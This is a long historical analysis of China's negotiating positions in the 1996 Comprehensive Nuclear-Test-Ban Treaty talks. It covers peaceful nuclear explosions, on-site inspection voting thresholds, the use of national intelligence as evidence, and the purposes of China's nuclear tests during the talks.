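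In the private meetings of the five nuclear powers, Sha then offered to accept the Australian wording in Article I if the others would accept a new Article II. This would have allowed the treaty's members, "notwithstanding the provisions of Article I", to permit a PNE by consensus. A consensus rule is far stricter than a four-fifths vote, since any one state could have refused. But the new article would have come directly after the ban and qualified it, and other delegations feared that it would make the ban less clear. They objected when they learned of the offer, and Ramaker's clean draft of 28 May did not mention PNEs.

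By then China had begun to signal that it would change its position. *In Focus* (1996), in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, reported that the final session had opened on an optimistic note because China was willing to be flexible about PNEs. On 5 June, Shuster (1996), in *China And Nuke Tests*, reported on the American network NPR that China would no longer support PNEs and that a major obstacle had gone.

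Sha told the conference the next day that China would "go along with a temporary ban on PNEs" so that the treaty could be finished on time. In return, he wanted a future review conference to reconsider the question. The Acronym Institute reported that month that China would support the Australian wording on those terms.

The Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Thirty-Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1996) contains the replies, given on 13 June, five days after another Chinese nuclear test. Switzerland welcomed Sha's statement. Germany's foreign minister said that the test had devalued the flexibility China had just shown. Japan urged China to accept the ban "without any conditions".

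Canada's ambassador, Mark Moher, rejected the whole concept and asked about "the who, when, where, why and how" of putting it into practice. He argued that any mention of peaceful nuclear explosions in the treaty would give them fresh recognition after 30 years of poor results and might encourage research. He suggested that China put its view into the negotiating history instead, by making a formal statement or by having the conference's president make one at the end of the talks.

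China still wanted the treaty to address PNEs, and on 18 June it circulated another version of Article II, under which every review conference would consider them. If the members agreed by consensus, they would immediately start work on arrangements for approving and carrying out explosions, with safeguards against any military benefit. Most delegations thought this went too far, but they had begun to worry that Sha's instructions left him little room to compromise and that China might refuse the treaty over the issue.

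Canada, which had often declared an "allergy" to PNEs, then worked with China to rewrite the text. They moved it from Article II to Article VIII, on reviews of the treaty, where it no longer qualified the ban. A review conference would consider PNEs only if a member asked, and a favourable decision would lead only to a proposal to amend the treaty, whereas China's version would have led straight to arrangements for an explosion. After a short discussion in the committee, Ramaker put this compromise into his draft of 28 June, and it stayed in the final treaty.

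### What Article VIII allows

PNEs are therefore illegal under the treaty, and they would stay illegal unless its members changed it. The text, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints in its briefing book on the NPT, sets out a long route to such a change through Articles VIII and VII:

1. The treaty enters into force, and ten years later its members hold a review conference, unless a majority of them decides otherwise.
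2. A member asks the conference to consider permitting underground nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. The conference must then do so.
3. The conference decides by consensus that such explosions may be permitted.
4. It works out an amendment that "shall preclude any military benefits" of the explosions.
5. A member sends the amendment to the treaty organisation's Director-General, who circulates it. Within 30 days, a majority of all members must say that they support considering it further.
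6. A special conference votes. A majority of all members must vote in favour, and no member may vote against.
7. Every state that voted in favour ratifies the amendment. It takes effect for all members 30 days after they have done so.

Johnson describes the vote at the special conference as a consensus, which is not quite exact, because a state may abstain or stay away without blocking an amendment, as long as a majority of all members votes for it. In practice this makes little difference, since any single state can block an amendment by voting no. Canada, Japan, Austria and others had said in 1996 that they opposed PNEs on principle, and they could refuse twice, at the review conference and at the special conference.

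The condition ruling out military benefits may be even harder to meet. The sponsors would have to describe a nuclear explosion from which a weapon designer could learn nothing useful, and none of the about 150 peaceful nuclear explosions that the two superpowers carried out had met that standard.

The route is also closed for now, because the review conference comes ten years after the treaty takes effect, and the treaty has not taken effect. As of September 2025, 35 of the 44 states whose ratification is required had ratified it. China is one of the other nine, so it is helping to keep its own clause out of use. If all nine ratified at the end of 2026, the treaty would take effect in mid-2027 and the review conference would fall in 2037. Later reviews would be held only if the members chose to hold them.

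China would not have been much worse off without the clause. Article VII lets any member propose an amendment at any time after the treaty takes effect, and it does not exclude amendments on PNEs. González Gálvez had made the same point in the spring. China could have gone straight to the special conference without needing consensus at the review conference.

Under Article VII, a proposal goes no further unless a majority of members asks to pursue it, but Article VIII lets a single member oblige a review conference to discuss PNEs. China also got the words "nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes" into the treaty, which kept Sha's phrase "temporary ban" defensible as a description of what his government had accepted. The Acronym Institute called the clause a "face-saver" at the time and reported that many states thought it served no purpose.

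The concession is easy to overstate, because under the treaty a conference considers PNEs only if a member requests it. The World Nuclear Association, for instance, correctly writes that China has asked for the issue to be reconsidered ten years after the treaty enters into force, but doesn't mention this condition.

### Was it a bargaining chip?

For the first two years, most delegates and observers in Geneva assumed that China did not really want PNEs and planned to drop the demand in exchange for something it valued more.

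The timing of the retreat supports the view that China had been holding several demands in reserve until it was ready to finish the talks. On 28 March Sha had said that China would compromise on some issues, but not unilaterally. On 6 June he gave up the exemption, dropped the separate articles on security assurances, and accepted for the first time that information from other states' satellites and sensors might play a supporting part in requests for inspections. He also told the conference, in words that Moher quoted a week later, that Beijing had "made a political decision to participate in earnest in the CTBT negotiations". On 8 June China announced that it would halt testing. According to the Acronym Institute, it concentrated on inspections from then on.

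It is less clear what China received in exchange. In public, Sha asked only for the review of PNEs, which was little to ask in return for giving up a bargaining chip. The five nuclear powers were discussing PNEs, inspections and entry into force as a package, so he may have won something in private. But the draft of 28 June, which contained the compromise on PNEs, still let a simple majority of the Executive Council approve an inspection, which China would not accept. China won a stricter rule only in August, when the vote on inspections had become, in the Acronym Institute's words, "a make or break issue" for it. If the PNE demand had been a bargaining chip, a careful negotiator would have kept it until then.

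China also defended the demand for more than two years against nearly everyone, including developing countries such as Mexico, Indonesia and Pakistan, whose good opinion it normally sought. Delegates who had thought the demand was a bluff grew less sure as they watched China put so much effort into it and lose prestige over it. This long defense is evidence against the view that China was responding mainly to outside opinion. If support from developing countries had decided the matter, China would presumably have dropped the demand long before June 1996.

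China's behaviour after 6 June also fits poorly with the bargaining-chip theory. By then it had given up the substance of its demand, and on 13 June Canada offered it a face-saving alternative, a statement for the record. China refused and kept pressing for an article in the treaty, at a time when inspections mattered far more to it. This persistence is what one would expect if China's own account were true, since a state that believed it might one day need the technology would insist on being able to raise the matter again. But embarrassment would explain it equally well, because Sha had called PNEs an important matter of principle and could hardly return to Beijing with nothing in the text. Johnson does not settle the question of the original motive, but thinks that by June the prestige China had staked on the issue had become a problem in itself.

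The argument inside the Chinese government could explain both China's long resistance and its sudden retreat. The leaders may have been counting on the exemption, as Gill and Medeiros suggest. The weapon scientists had the most to gain from it, and in December 1995 they were still presenting reasons to use it. If Beijing kept the demand alive largely for their sake, its diplomats would have had little freedom to trade it away, however isolated they were. Once the leadership had decided to stop testing over the military's objections, it no longer had much reason to defend the exemption, even if nobody in Geneva was offering anything for it. There is no direct evidence for this, but the idea that the demand was simply a bargaining chip explains only the retreat.

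## On-site inspections and the use of national intelligence

After June 1996 China put most of its effort into the rules for inspections. Governments still disagreed about how many of them had to approve before inspectors could enter a country, and about whether an accuser could rely on its own satellites, sensors and spies. The rules on evidence would determine which states could make an accusation. China lost the argument over those rules but protected itself through the voting rules, which determined how much support an accuser needed.

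### How an inspection would work

The treaty's shared network of instruments, the International Monitoring System (IMS), is meant to have 170 seismic stations, 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive particles, 60 that pick up very low-frequency sound and 11 that listen for explosions under water. From a distance, though, a small underground explosion can look much like an earthquake or a mining blast, and a visit to the spot may be the only way to settle the question. The CTBTO (2023), the Vienna organisation that is building the network, publishes the full treaty text, which sets out these steps for an on-site inspection (OSI):

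1. A member state sends a request to the Executive Council, the treaty's 51-member governing body, and to the organisation's Director-General. The accused state hears of it within six hours and has 72 hours to answer the Director-General's questions.
2. The Council votes within 96 hours of receiving the request. At least 30 members must vote in favour.
3. The inspectors reach the country within six days of the request.
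4. They may search one continuous area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, starting with the least intrusive methods.
5. Within 25 days of the Council's approval they send it a progress report. They then carry on unless a majority of all its members votes to stop them.
6. They need a majority vote to drill, and another to stay longer than 60 days. An extension can add up to 70 days.
7. The Council reviews their report and considers whether the accused broke the treaty, and also whether the accuser abused its right to ask.

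The accused state has a right to what negotiators called managed access, which lets it shield secrets unrelated to the treaty, for instance by keeping inspectors out of part of a site. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it has complied, and it may not use this right to hide a violation. The inspectors record how much access they got, so a state that refuses too much draws attention to itself.

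Nobody has yet carried out an inspection under these rules, because they apply only once the treaty is in force.

### Why the timetable mattered

An expert group led by John Zucca, an American delegate, listed the traces that inspectors might find. Some, such as craters, underground cavities, rubble and radioactivity trapped in the rock, last a long time, but others fade quickly. The shattered rock around an explosion settles in a series of small aftershocks, which soon become rarer, and any radioactive xenon that leaks to the surface decays. A violator can also clear away debris or alter the roads that served the site.

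According to Johnson's history for UNIDIR, Chinese experts arguing that gas detection belonged in inspections and not in the monitoring network said that one of these gases, xenon-133, would be gone after two weeks. But China also proposed a timetable under which inspectors would have arrived too late to find this evidence. The accuser and the accused would first have had to consult for up to three days, and the organisation would then have had up to three weeks to consider the request and prepare, so inspectors might have set out 24 days after the process began. Xenon-133 loses half its radioactivity about every five days, so only about 4 per cent would have been left by then, compared with about 45 per cent after the six days that the treaty allows.

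Pakistan replied that there was no reason to hurry inspections, because a state could hide a test so well that gas leaks and aftershocks would be negligible. That may be true of the most careful violator, but no violator can be sure in advance that its test won't leak, and the prospect of inspectors arriving within a week makes testing less attractive.

### Red light and green light

Delegates called the two ways of deciding on an inspection "red light" and "green light". Under a red-light rule, an inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it, while under a green-light rule it goes ahead only if the Council votes in favour. The names confused some observers because the red-light rule makes it easier for the accuser to get an inspection.

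The United States originally wanted inspections to proceed automatically unless two thirds of the 51-member Council voted against them, while China wanted each inspection to require a two-thirds vote in favor. Two thirds of the Council is 34 votes, so 18 members could have kept an inspection going under the American rule by not opposing it, or blocked one under the Chinese rule by not supporting it.

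The United States and China also had different purposes for phased inspections. The United States had proposed phases so that a team with limited powers could arrive early and a more intrusive one could follow if doubts remained. China suggested a first phase of up to 15 days and a second of up to 30, each requiring a two-thirds vote of the Council beforehand, so an accuser would have had to win the Council's approval twice.

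China had more support on inspections than it ever had on peaceful nuclear explosions. Like China, India and Pakistan wanted compulsory consultation and a vote of two thirds or three quarters. Russia preferred a single decision within seven days, but also wanted a two-thirds vote in favour.

Israel usually stayed close to American positions, but feared that hostile neighbours would use inspections to get into its nuclear facility at Dimona. It asked for a two-thirds vote and ten days of consultation, more than China wanted. It also sought the right to exclude sensitive sites from the start, whereas the United States insisted that restrictions on access be the exception. Unlike China, Israel opposed phased inspections and was willing to give national intelligence a limited role.

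Developing countries were divided on inspections, although China often said that it spoke for them. Egypt thought an inspection should go ahead once a state had asked for it, and stop only if the request proved baseless. Egypt recorded this objection in the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on a Nuclear Test Ban* (1996).

### Whose evidence counts

National technical means (NTM) are a state's own tools for monitoring other states. According to the Acronym Institute, delegations in Geneva used the term in very different ways. Some meant seismic stations, satellites and similar sensors owned by one country. Others also counted intercepted communications, and the broadest use included spies, leaks and whistleblowers.

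China objected to the use of national technical means (NTM) as grounds for inspecting another state, though not to states having them. In September 1995 it declared that it would not accept inspections triggered by NTM or by "any other information", a phrase other delegations had been using to get around the dispute.

The first of China's three reasons was espionage, which Sha said his country would never allow a treaty to legitimise. Russia shared this concern and wanted to rule out intercepted communications and human sources. China may also have had more to lose from spying than the larger powers, since a small arsenal depends more on concealment, though its diplomats did not put it that way.

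China also complained that states had unequal means of verification. Every member would see IMS data, which would go through technical checks, but only a few rich states had advanced satellites. Sha said in a speech on 1 August 1996, recorded in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seventh Hundred and Forty Third Plenary Meeting* (1996), that these states would decide "what, how and when and against whom" to use. Most non-aligned countries agreed with China for the first two years of the talks.

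Finally, China and Pakistan both said that false American intelligence had already harmed them. Sha told the conference that China's experience of such abuse was "all too painful". He gave no example, but a recent one was the 1993 case of the *Yinhe*, a Chinese cargo ship that the United States accused of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. A search in a Saudi port found none.

The United States replied by citing Iraq, which was found in 1991 to have hidden a well-developed nuclear weapons programme from international inspectors. American delegates concluded that nobody could rely on a multilateral system alone. They also pointed to the negotiating mandate, which called for a treaty that was "effectively" as well as "multilaterally" verifiable.

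Iraq was a good example of an international system missing a hidden programme. But China disputed that one government's intelligence is reliable enough to justify accusing another, and the Iraqi case did not show that it is. American claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion turned out to be wrong.

A better argument for national technical means was that a state planning to cheat could estimate what the International Monitoring System was likely to detect and keep its explosion below that level. It could not do the same with secret American or Russian sensors. Allowing data from those sensors as evidence would make cheating riskier, but it would also let their owners choose whom to accuse. A state with few sensors of its own has more reason to worry about selective accusations.

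The Clinton administration also had a domestic reason to want clear permission to use national technical means (NTM). The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had indicated that without it they would not certify the treaty as verifiable when the Senate considered it. Stephen Ledogar, the American ambassador, told other delegations that the issue was a treaty-breaker for his government.

The United States wanted the treaty's data centre to do little more than process and distribute measurements. Each state would then have to interpret them itself, which favoured the few with the experts and equipment to do so. Germany, a US ally, argued for much more filtering at the centre. In May 1996 the United States accepted a compromise under which the centre screens out events that look natural or non-nuclear, applies a member's own criteria if asked, and gives technical help. This helped states without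 large seismology programmes to make accusations or judge those made by others.

### China's satellites and pulse sensors

China proposed that the treaty have its own international satellite network, paid for by the members, instead of relying on national satellites. It also proposed about 60 ground sensors to detect the electromagnetic pulse (EMP), the burst of radio energy that a nuclear explosion gives off. It said the satellites and sensors would locate explosions high in the atmosphere quickly and precisely, and that the sensors would be fairly cheap.

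Only Pakistan supported the satellites. Most delegations thought a dedicated network would cost far too much, especially as the treaty organisation could get satellite information from governments and commercial operators. The electromagnetic pulse sensors attracted wider interest, but lightning also produces such pulses and might set off many false alarms. China suggested using software to distinguish lightning from nuclear explosions, but other experts doubted that it would work.

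Lewis counted the satellite network among China's "treaty-killing proposals", but the demand did have a rationale. China accepted that satellite information was useful but rejected information that belonged to a single state. As the Acronym Institute observed, this left it little option but to ask for shared satellites. The proposal could also have served to delay the talks, since its cost made refusal almost certain.

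The network of satellites and electromagnetic pulse sensors would not have solved China's problem, even if other states had paid for it. These systems are most useful for detecting explosions in the air or in space. A state that wanted to cheat would more likely test underground, where the United States would still have had its own seismic and intelligence sources.

Ramaker left satellites and electromagnetic-pulse sensors out of his drafts. China then dropped its objection to the low-frequency sound stations, which it had called unnecessary if the treaty included those two technologies. It also accepted radioactive-gas detectors at 40 of the air-sampling stations, although its experts had been the only ones in their group to oppose them.

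The treaty commits its members to examine satellite and EMP monitoring. The Acronym Institute wrote that the Executive Council could add such technologies by consensus, without an amendment conference. But the treaty text published by the CTBTO requires the full amendment procedure for any new monitoring technology, so one negative vote could keep China's sensors out.

### Attempts at a compromise on evidence

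Several governments tried to make the vote needed for an inspection depend on the type of evidence behind the request. France suggested giving data from the International Monitoring System (IMS) more weight than data from national technical means (NTM). In February 1996 Australia included this idea in a model treaty. If a request relied on IMS data, the first phase of an inspection would go ahead unless two thirds of the Council objected. If it relied only on NTM, two thirds would have to approve.

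Iran's draft, from the same month, required inspection requests to be based on IMS data, which other information could only supplement. Yet Iran also proposed that the first phase of an inspection should go ahead unless three quarters of the Council voted against it, which favored the accuser even more than the American rule did. Iran had been among the firmest opponents of NTM, so some of the resistance to inspections evidently came from opposition to accusations based on secret evidence.

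The United States rejected these compromises because they would not satisfy its intelligence agencies or the Senate. Ramaker had little time to reconcile the American delegation, which insisted on NTM, with the Chinese delegation, which refused it. His draft of 28 June 1996 let a state base its request for an inspection on IMS data, on "relevant technical information" from NTM, or on both. The information from NTM had to be obtained by methods "consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". The draft also included a clause on respect for the sovereignty of states.

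China had already shifted its position on 6 June, when Sha accepted a supporting role for other states' satellites and sensors. On 1 August he still objected that the draft treated these national technical means as equal to the International Monitoring System and let them trigger an inspection by themselves. He wanted the treaty to exclude spying completely and to specify which national means it allowed. For a suspected underground explosion, he wanted the accusing state to produce seismic data that ruled out an earthquake.

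He got none of this into the text. On 9 August Ramaker read out a statement listing the draft's safeguards against abuse, such as the rule that verification must use "objective information". The statement mostly repeated existing clauses. In June China had refused to accept a statement for the record on peaceful nuclear explosions, but it had to settle for one on intelligence.

Governments also left Geneva with different ideas of what they had agreed. Pakistan said there had been "a clear understanding" that the legal wording excluded espionage, and Iran and Algeria read it the same way. Cuba complained that the text did not exclude espionage. China declared that it kept its "consistent position on NTMs", whatever the treaty said. The United States, Britain, France and four other Western governments replied in the same Conference on Disarmament committee report that such national statements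 had no authority over the treaty's interpretation.

China's side can reasonably argue that the word "technical" excludes reports from human spies. Intercepted communications are harder to exclude, because interception is technical and states disagree about when it breaks international law.

### From 26 votes to 30

Ramaker first sought a middle position on the vote. His draft of 28 May required the Council to approve an inspection before it could go ahead, as China wanted, but only by a simple majority, or 26 votes. The Americans, whom he had consulted beforehand, said they could "live with it", but Sha said China could not.

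Sha based his main argument on the draft treaty, which required a simple majority of the Council for matters of procedure and two thirds for matters of substance. He asked what could count as a matter of substance if an inspection, the last resort against a suspected violator, did not. He said nobody had ever answered him. It was a good debating point, but a treaty may set a special rule for any decision, and this draft set one for inspections.

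Holum, the American arms control director, pointed to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection in effect needed support from a quarter of the council. Sha argued that the comparison did not hold because remote sensors can detect a nuclear explosion, so there is less need to send inspectors quickly.

In June Ledogar declared his position on inspections and NTM vital, and Sha echoed him by calling the vote a "make or break" issue. On 13 June Canada's Mark Moher, who was moderating the talks on inspections, told the Conference on Disarmament that he was increasingly concerned about how much remained to be reconciled before the end of the month. In private meetings of the five nuclear powers, Britain, France and Russia said they would accept a three-fifths majority. The United States refused, and Ramaker kept the simple majority in his draft of 28 June, which Sha warned that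 China could not sign.

President Clinton endorsed that draft on 26 July and asked every government to accept it "without change". Holum repeated the message in Geneva on 1 August and argued that the choice was now between this treaty and none. He said the text already leaned towards protecting the inspected state and that the United States could "barely" accept it.

Sha spoke immediately after him. He said China would not have inspectors "coming and going like international tourists". He then formally proposed 30 votes, halfway between a simple majority and two thirds, and said that colleagues from other countries had first suggested the number. He also offered a graded rule:

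- 26 votes for a request based only on IMS data
- 30 votes for a mixture of IMS data and NTM
- 34 votes for NTM alone

Pakistan said the same day that it could accept this scale. The scale would have met much of China's complaint about unequal evidence, and it would have made inspections based on evidence open to everyone easier than China had ever offered. But it would also have given national intelligence less weight under the treaty, which the United States had refused to accept since the winter.

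After intensive talks with China in early August, and under pressure from the other nuclear powers, the Americans chose a fixed number and agreed to replace a majority with "at least 30 affirmative votes". Ramaker announced the change, the only substantive one to his June draft, on 9 August. According to the Acronym Institute, he tried to present it as one of several procedural corrections, having refused to reopen the text for countries unhappy with the preamble or with entry into force.

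### Was it a trade?

The outcome looks like a trade in which the United States could use its intelligence to support inspection requests and China made inspections harder to approve. Sha encouraged that impression on 1 August by calling China's acceptance of national technical means (NTM) "a major concession" and describing the rules for launching an inspection as the last major problem. The Acronym Institute also reported that China accepted the wording on NTM and then concentrated on the vote needed to approve an inspection.

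The order of events fits a direct bargain less well. China began to give way on NTM on 6 June and got no change to the vote in the draft of 28 June. That draft already contained the wording on NTM that the United States needed, so by August the Americans did not have to make a concession to get it. According to Johnson's account for UNIDIR, they conceded because India was rejecting the treaty and Washington did not want China to walk out as well.

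The rules on evidence and voting were still connected. If secret evidence could start an inspection, China needed a higher number of votes to be required for approval. A high threshold has much the same effect as a rule on evidence, because an accuser that needs 30 votes has to show enough of its information to persuade governments outside its alliance.

China's position in the August talks supports its own account that it feared abusive inspections, and was not just stalling until its tests were done. It had already carried out its last test, so delay no longer helped its weapon programme, but it still told the Americans that it could not sign without a stricter voting rule for inspections. Its earlier softening on NTM is more consistent with stalling, since it came two days before China announced that it would soon stop testing.

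Nobody knows whether China would have signed a treaty with a 26-vote threshold for inspections, because the United States gave way rather than test Sha's threat. The threat may have been a bluff. Sha had already come down from 34 votes to 30, which suggests that Beijing had given him some room to negotiate, and a refusal would have set China against almost every other government over four votes.

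### What 30 votes means

Only votes in favour count, so an abstention or absence helps the accused state as much as a vote against. The treaty lets the accuser and the accused take part in the debate only "without voting", so if both have seats on the Council, the 30 votes must come from the other 49 members.

The 51 seats on the Executive Council are divided among six regions: ten for Africa, seven for Eastern Europe, nine for Latin America and the Caribbean, seven for the Middle East and South Asia, ten for North America and Western Europe, and eight for South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East, the region that includes China. Each region fills at least a third of its seats using criteria such as monitoring stations, expertise and contributions to the budget. China objected to the budget criterion, but it would rank high enough under the criteria to expect a permanent seat in practice.

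If the United States accused China while both were on the Council, the other Western members and the Eastern Europeans, including Russia, would have 16 votes between them. Latin America's votes would bring the total to 25.

| | 26 votes needed | 30 votes needed | 34 votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld votes that block, if all 51 can vote | 26 | 22 | 18 |
| Withheld votes that block, if accuser and accused cannot vote | 24 | 20 | 16 |
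| Further votes the United States needs with all Western and Eastern European members behind it | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| Further votes it needs if all Latin American members join them | 1 | 5 | 9 |

With a simple majority, China would have needed 24 other members to withhold their votes. Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, and the rest of China's own region have exactly 24 votes, so China would have needed every one of them. Japan and Australia, which belong to China's region and have strong claims to a seat, had both condemned Chinese tests. China's fear that the United States and its allies would outvote it was therefore reasonable, although Ledogar gave it little weight.

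Approving an on-site inspection takes 30 votes, so China can block an inspection of its territory if 20 members don't vote for it. Two regional groups, Africa and the Middle East and South Asia, have 17 members between them, so China would need three more from other regions. Under its original demand for a 34-vote threshold, China would have needed only 16 members, one fewer than those two groups have.

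Raising the approval threshold from 26 votes to 30 let China lose the votes of Japan, Australia and two other neighbours and still block an inspection. This did not give China anything like a veto, because it would still need the goodwill of most African and Middle Eastern governments, which do not vote as a bloc. Egypt had wanted easier inspections, and Israel and India are in the same region as Pakistan and Iran.

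The rule protects the United States even better than it protects China. If China accused the United States, the 16 other Western and Eastern European members would need only four more members to withhold their votes, compared with eight under a simple majority. The Americans argued for easy inspections throughout, but they are less likely than China to face one because they have more allies on the Council.

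### How far China weakened verification

The four extra votes restricted inspections much less than the earlier change from a "red light" to a "green light" procedure. Under the original American proposal, an accuser could have got its inspection if 17 other members declined to vote against it. Ramaker's draft of 28 May already required 26 members to vote in favour. China pushed hard for that change, but so did India, Pakistan, Israel and Russia, and it would probably have happened without China.

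China lost on most of the other points that determine what inspectors can find. Inspectors arrive within six days of a request, while some of the radioactive xenon from a test would still be present. They can stay for up to 130 days, where China had proposed 45. Starting an inspection requires a vote of approval, but after the inspectors' first report it continues unless 26 members of the Executive Council vote to end it. China had wanted continuation to require 34 votes. Drilling, the most intrusive step, requires fewer votes than starting the inspection. China also accepted inspectors' flights over its territory for the first time.

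The treaty also contains some protection against harassment. No state has to accept two inspections at the same time. If the Council finds a request frivolous or abusive, it can make the requesting state pay for the preparations, bar that state from requesting inspections for a while, or suspend its right to sit on the Council. These penalties address much of what Sha said he feared without making well-founded requests harder.

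Sha argued that the number of votes required would hardly matter in a real case, since even a four-fifths rule would not protect a state that had carried out a nuclear explosion. He was probably right about large explosions. The IMS would record the explosion and every member could examine the data, so an inspection would add little, and few governments would want to defend the tester.

The voting threshold matters when the suspected explosion is very small or well hidden and the accused country has many friends. The IMS might record only a faint signal, and the best evidence might come from a satellite or an intercept that the accuser does not want to show to 49 other governments. Members under pressure from both sides could abstain, and each abstention would count against the inspection. An inspection would also be most useful in such a case. Belgium's ambassador complained that the deterrent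 effect of the whole inspection system had disappeared in "a cumbersome and complicated procedure".

That was too harsh, because a state that violated the treaty still could not be sure of denying its accuser 20 votes within four days. But a major power with good relations in Africa and the Middle East, such as China, has a fair chance of doing so.

China has since helped prepare for the on-site inspections that it tried to restrict in the talks. It arranged with the CTBTO to host a technical workshop on inspections in Yangzhou in November 2013. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that China had also donated two Chinese-developed detectors for radioactive gases to a large practice inspection in 2014.

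## Nuclear tests during the talks and the 1996 moratorium

China tested nuclear weapons seven times between October 1993, when it promised to conclude a ban, and 30 July 1996, when its moratorium began. Six of those tests took place during the talks. Comparing their dates with those of China's concessions in Geneva may show whether China made the concessions because its weapon programme was ending or because other governments were pressing it.

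### The seven tests

The yields in this table are CIA estimates that Medalia reprinted for the US Congress in *Chinese Nuclear Testing and Warhead Development* (1997). Most of the events come from Johnson's UNIDIR history of the talks.

| Date | Yield (kilotons) | In Geneva or New York |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1993 | 20–40 | The UN General Assembly is meeting in New York. The talks open in January. |
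| 10 June 1994 | 10–40 | Marín Bosch is preparing a clean draft, which he means to table by 1 July. |
| 7 October 1994 | 40–150 | The Geneva session is over, and diplomats are discussing the treaty informally at the General Assembly. |
| 15 May 1995 | 40–150 | The NPT conference in New York extended that treaty four days ago. The UN Disarmament Commission is now in session. |
| 17 August 1995 | 20–80 | France and the United States accepted zero yield the week before. |
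| 8 June 1996 | 20–80 | Two days ago Sha gave up the exemption for peaceful explosions. |
| 29 July 1996 | 1–5 | The talks resume in Geneva the same day. |

These yields are rough because the CIA took them from open sources, mainly press reports. Johnson puts the May 1995 test at 85 to 110 kilotons. Australian government seismologists estimated the last test at 1 to 5 kilotons, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website. IRIS, an American seismology consortium, estimated it at about 10 kilotons.

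China may also have tested in September 1995. In declassified papers published by Richelson (2006) in *U.S. Intelligence on Russian and Chinese Nuclear Testing Activities, 1990-2000*, CIA analysts reported a likely explosion early that month and weighed three explanations for it. The CIA left this event out of the list it released in December 1996, but that list is based on public sources, so the omission does not show that analysts with secret data had changed their minds.

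China's pace of testing was fast only by its own recent standards. Medalia's table lists nine tests in the eleven years from 1981 to 1991 and nine in the five years from 1992 to 1996, but never more than two in a year.

### What the tests were for

In the 1990s China was developing the mobile DF-31 missile and a submarine-launched version, the JL-2, each intended to carry about 700 kilograms. Medalia doubted that China could deploy such missiles, or get full use from them, without warheads that released more energy for their weight. A lighter warhead lets a missile fly farther; on the American Trident II, each extra kilogram reduces range by about 3.7 kilometres. Lighter warheads also leave room for decoys or for several warheads on one missile.

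Medalia had two kinds of physical evidence that the tests were for developing warheads. Most of China's tests under about 100 kilotons released 10 kilotons or less between 1972 and 1992, but from 1993 all of these smaller tests except the last released well over 20. The location of the tests had also changed. At Lop Nur, the test site in Xinjiang, engineers dug horizontal tunnels in the mountainous west and drilled vertical shafts in the flatter east. Tunnels have room to expose military equipment to an explosion, while shafts are better suited to measuring the bomb itself. Of nine tests in the 1990s that seismologists could locate, seven were in the east. This is reasonable evidence of warhead development, though it depends on China having used tunnels and shafts much as the United States did.

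A newer account goes further. Zhang, in *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing*, uses Chinese-language sources to work out the aim of each test. Hui Zhang is a Beijing-trained physicist at Harvard, and according to Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*, a review of the book, he counts 46 Chinese tests, one more than the usual total. Schneider (2026), in *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability*, summarises what Zhang found about two warheads:

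- The "535", tested in 1992 and meant for the DF-31, weighed 210 kilograms and yielded 425 kilotons.
- The "5×5", developed between 1992 and 1996 for a larger missile, the DF-41, weighed 95 kilograms and yielded 95 kilotons. Zhang made up this name because he did not know the real one.

Both designs used gas boosting, where a little deuterium and tritium inside the primary makes it explode more powerfully, so it can be smaller. Schneider writes that the Chinese weapon designer Xue Bencheng called one of the 1996 tests "a great spanning leap" towards miniaturisation. Zhang connects that test and several earlier ones with the 5×5.

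If Zhang is right, China had achieved more with its tests by 1996 than most Western analysts thought. Lewis thought the October 1993 test was the first full-scale test of the DF-31's warhead, and that China gave up the chance to develop a much lighter one by signing the treaty. In Zhang's account, China had already tested the DF-31's warhead and used the later tests to develop one less than half as heavy. The estimated yields fit this account fairly well. Of the seven tests, only those of October 1994 and May 1995 have estimated yield ranges that reach 95 kilotons, so they could have been full-power tests of the 5×5.

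Zhang's figures are still reconstructions, and some do not match the other evidence. The CIA estimated the two 1992 tests at 15 kilotons and 700 to 1,800 kilotons, and neither estimate includes the 425 kilotons of the 535. Schneider, a former Pentagon official, is also an advocate who wants the United States to resume testing and stresses how far China has advanced.

China said its final test was for safety, and its weapons did have a safety problem. Reed (2008), in *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996*, describes two tours of the Chinese weapon complex in 1990 by Danny Stillman, an intelligence officer from the American laboratory at Los Alamos. Stillman's hosts admitted that their weapons were not "one point safe", meaning that an accidental detonation of the chemical explosive could have caused some nuclear yield. A successful test of one-point safety releases almost no nuclear energy,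 but the last Chinese test released the equivalent of at least a thousand tonnes of TNT. If the purpose was safety, the designers were more likely checking that a warhead redesigned to be safer still worked.

Poole (1996), in *China's last explosion ends nuclear tests*, a report for *The Independent*, thought the low yield suggested other purposes. China might have been calibrating its instruments for later computer simulations or testing a single component, such as a trigger. It had good reason to want such data. Reed writes that in 1990 its weapon researchers had one supercomputer able to model an explosion in two dimensions, and that it was in Changsha, 1,300 kilometres from the designers in Beijing, who travelled there to use it until a second machine was running in Beijing in 1993.

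Prestige may have played a part too. In October 1994 a senior Foreign Ministry official told Western reporters that China needed a little more testing "just to show that we can do it", so that nobody would try to blackmail it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Plans 'a Few More' Nuclear Tests* (1994). The official may have been avoiding technical questions, and the remark explains neither the shift in yields nor the work on a lighter warhead.

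### The American offer and the spying charges

According to the same article, Perry visited China in October 1994, less than two weeks after a Chinese test, partly to argue against further ones. He told a news conference that he had discussed computer simulation as a way of "eliminating the need for testing", and that the two sides might exchange information as far as security allowed. This account is better evidence about his offer of simulation technology than the later newspaper column that described the offer as a reward for signing.

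Perry therefore did raise the idea, but he did not publicly make it conditional on China's signing the treaty. The Foreign Ministry official said that China was interested but that the plan might not be "politically feasible", because countries without nuclear weapons would see it as another form of proliferation. Neither newspaper gives any sign that the United States later supplied anything.

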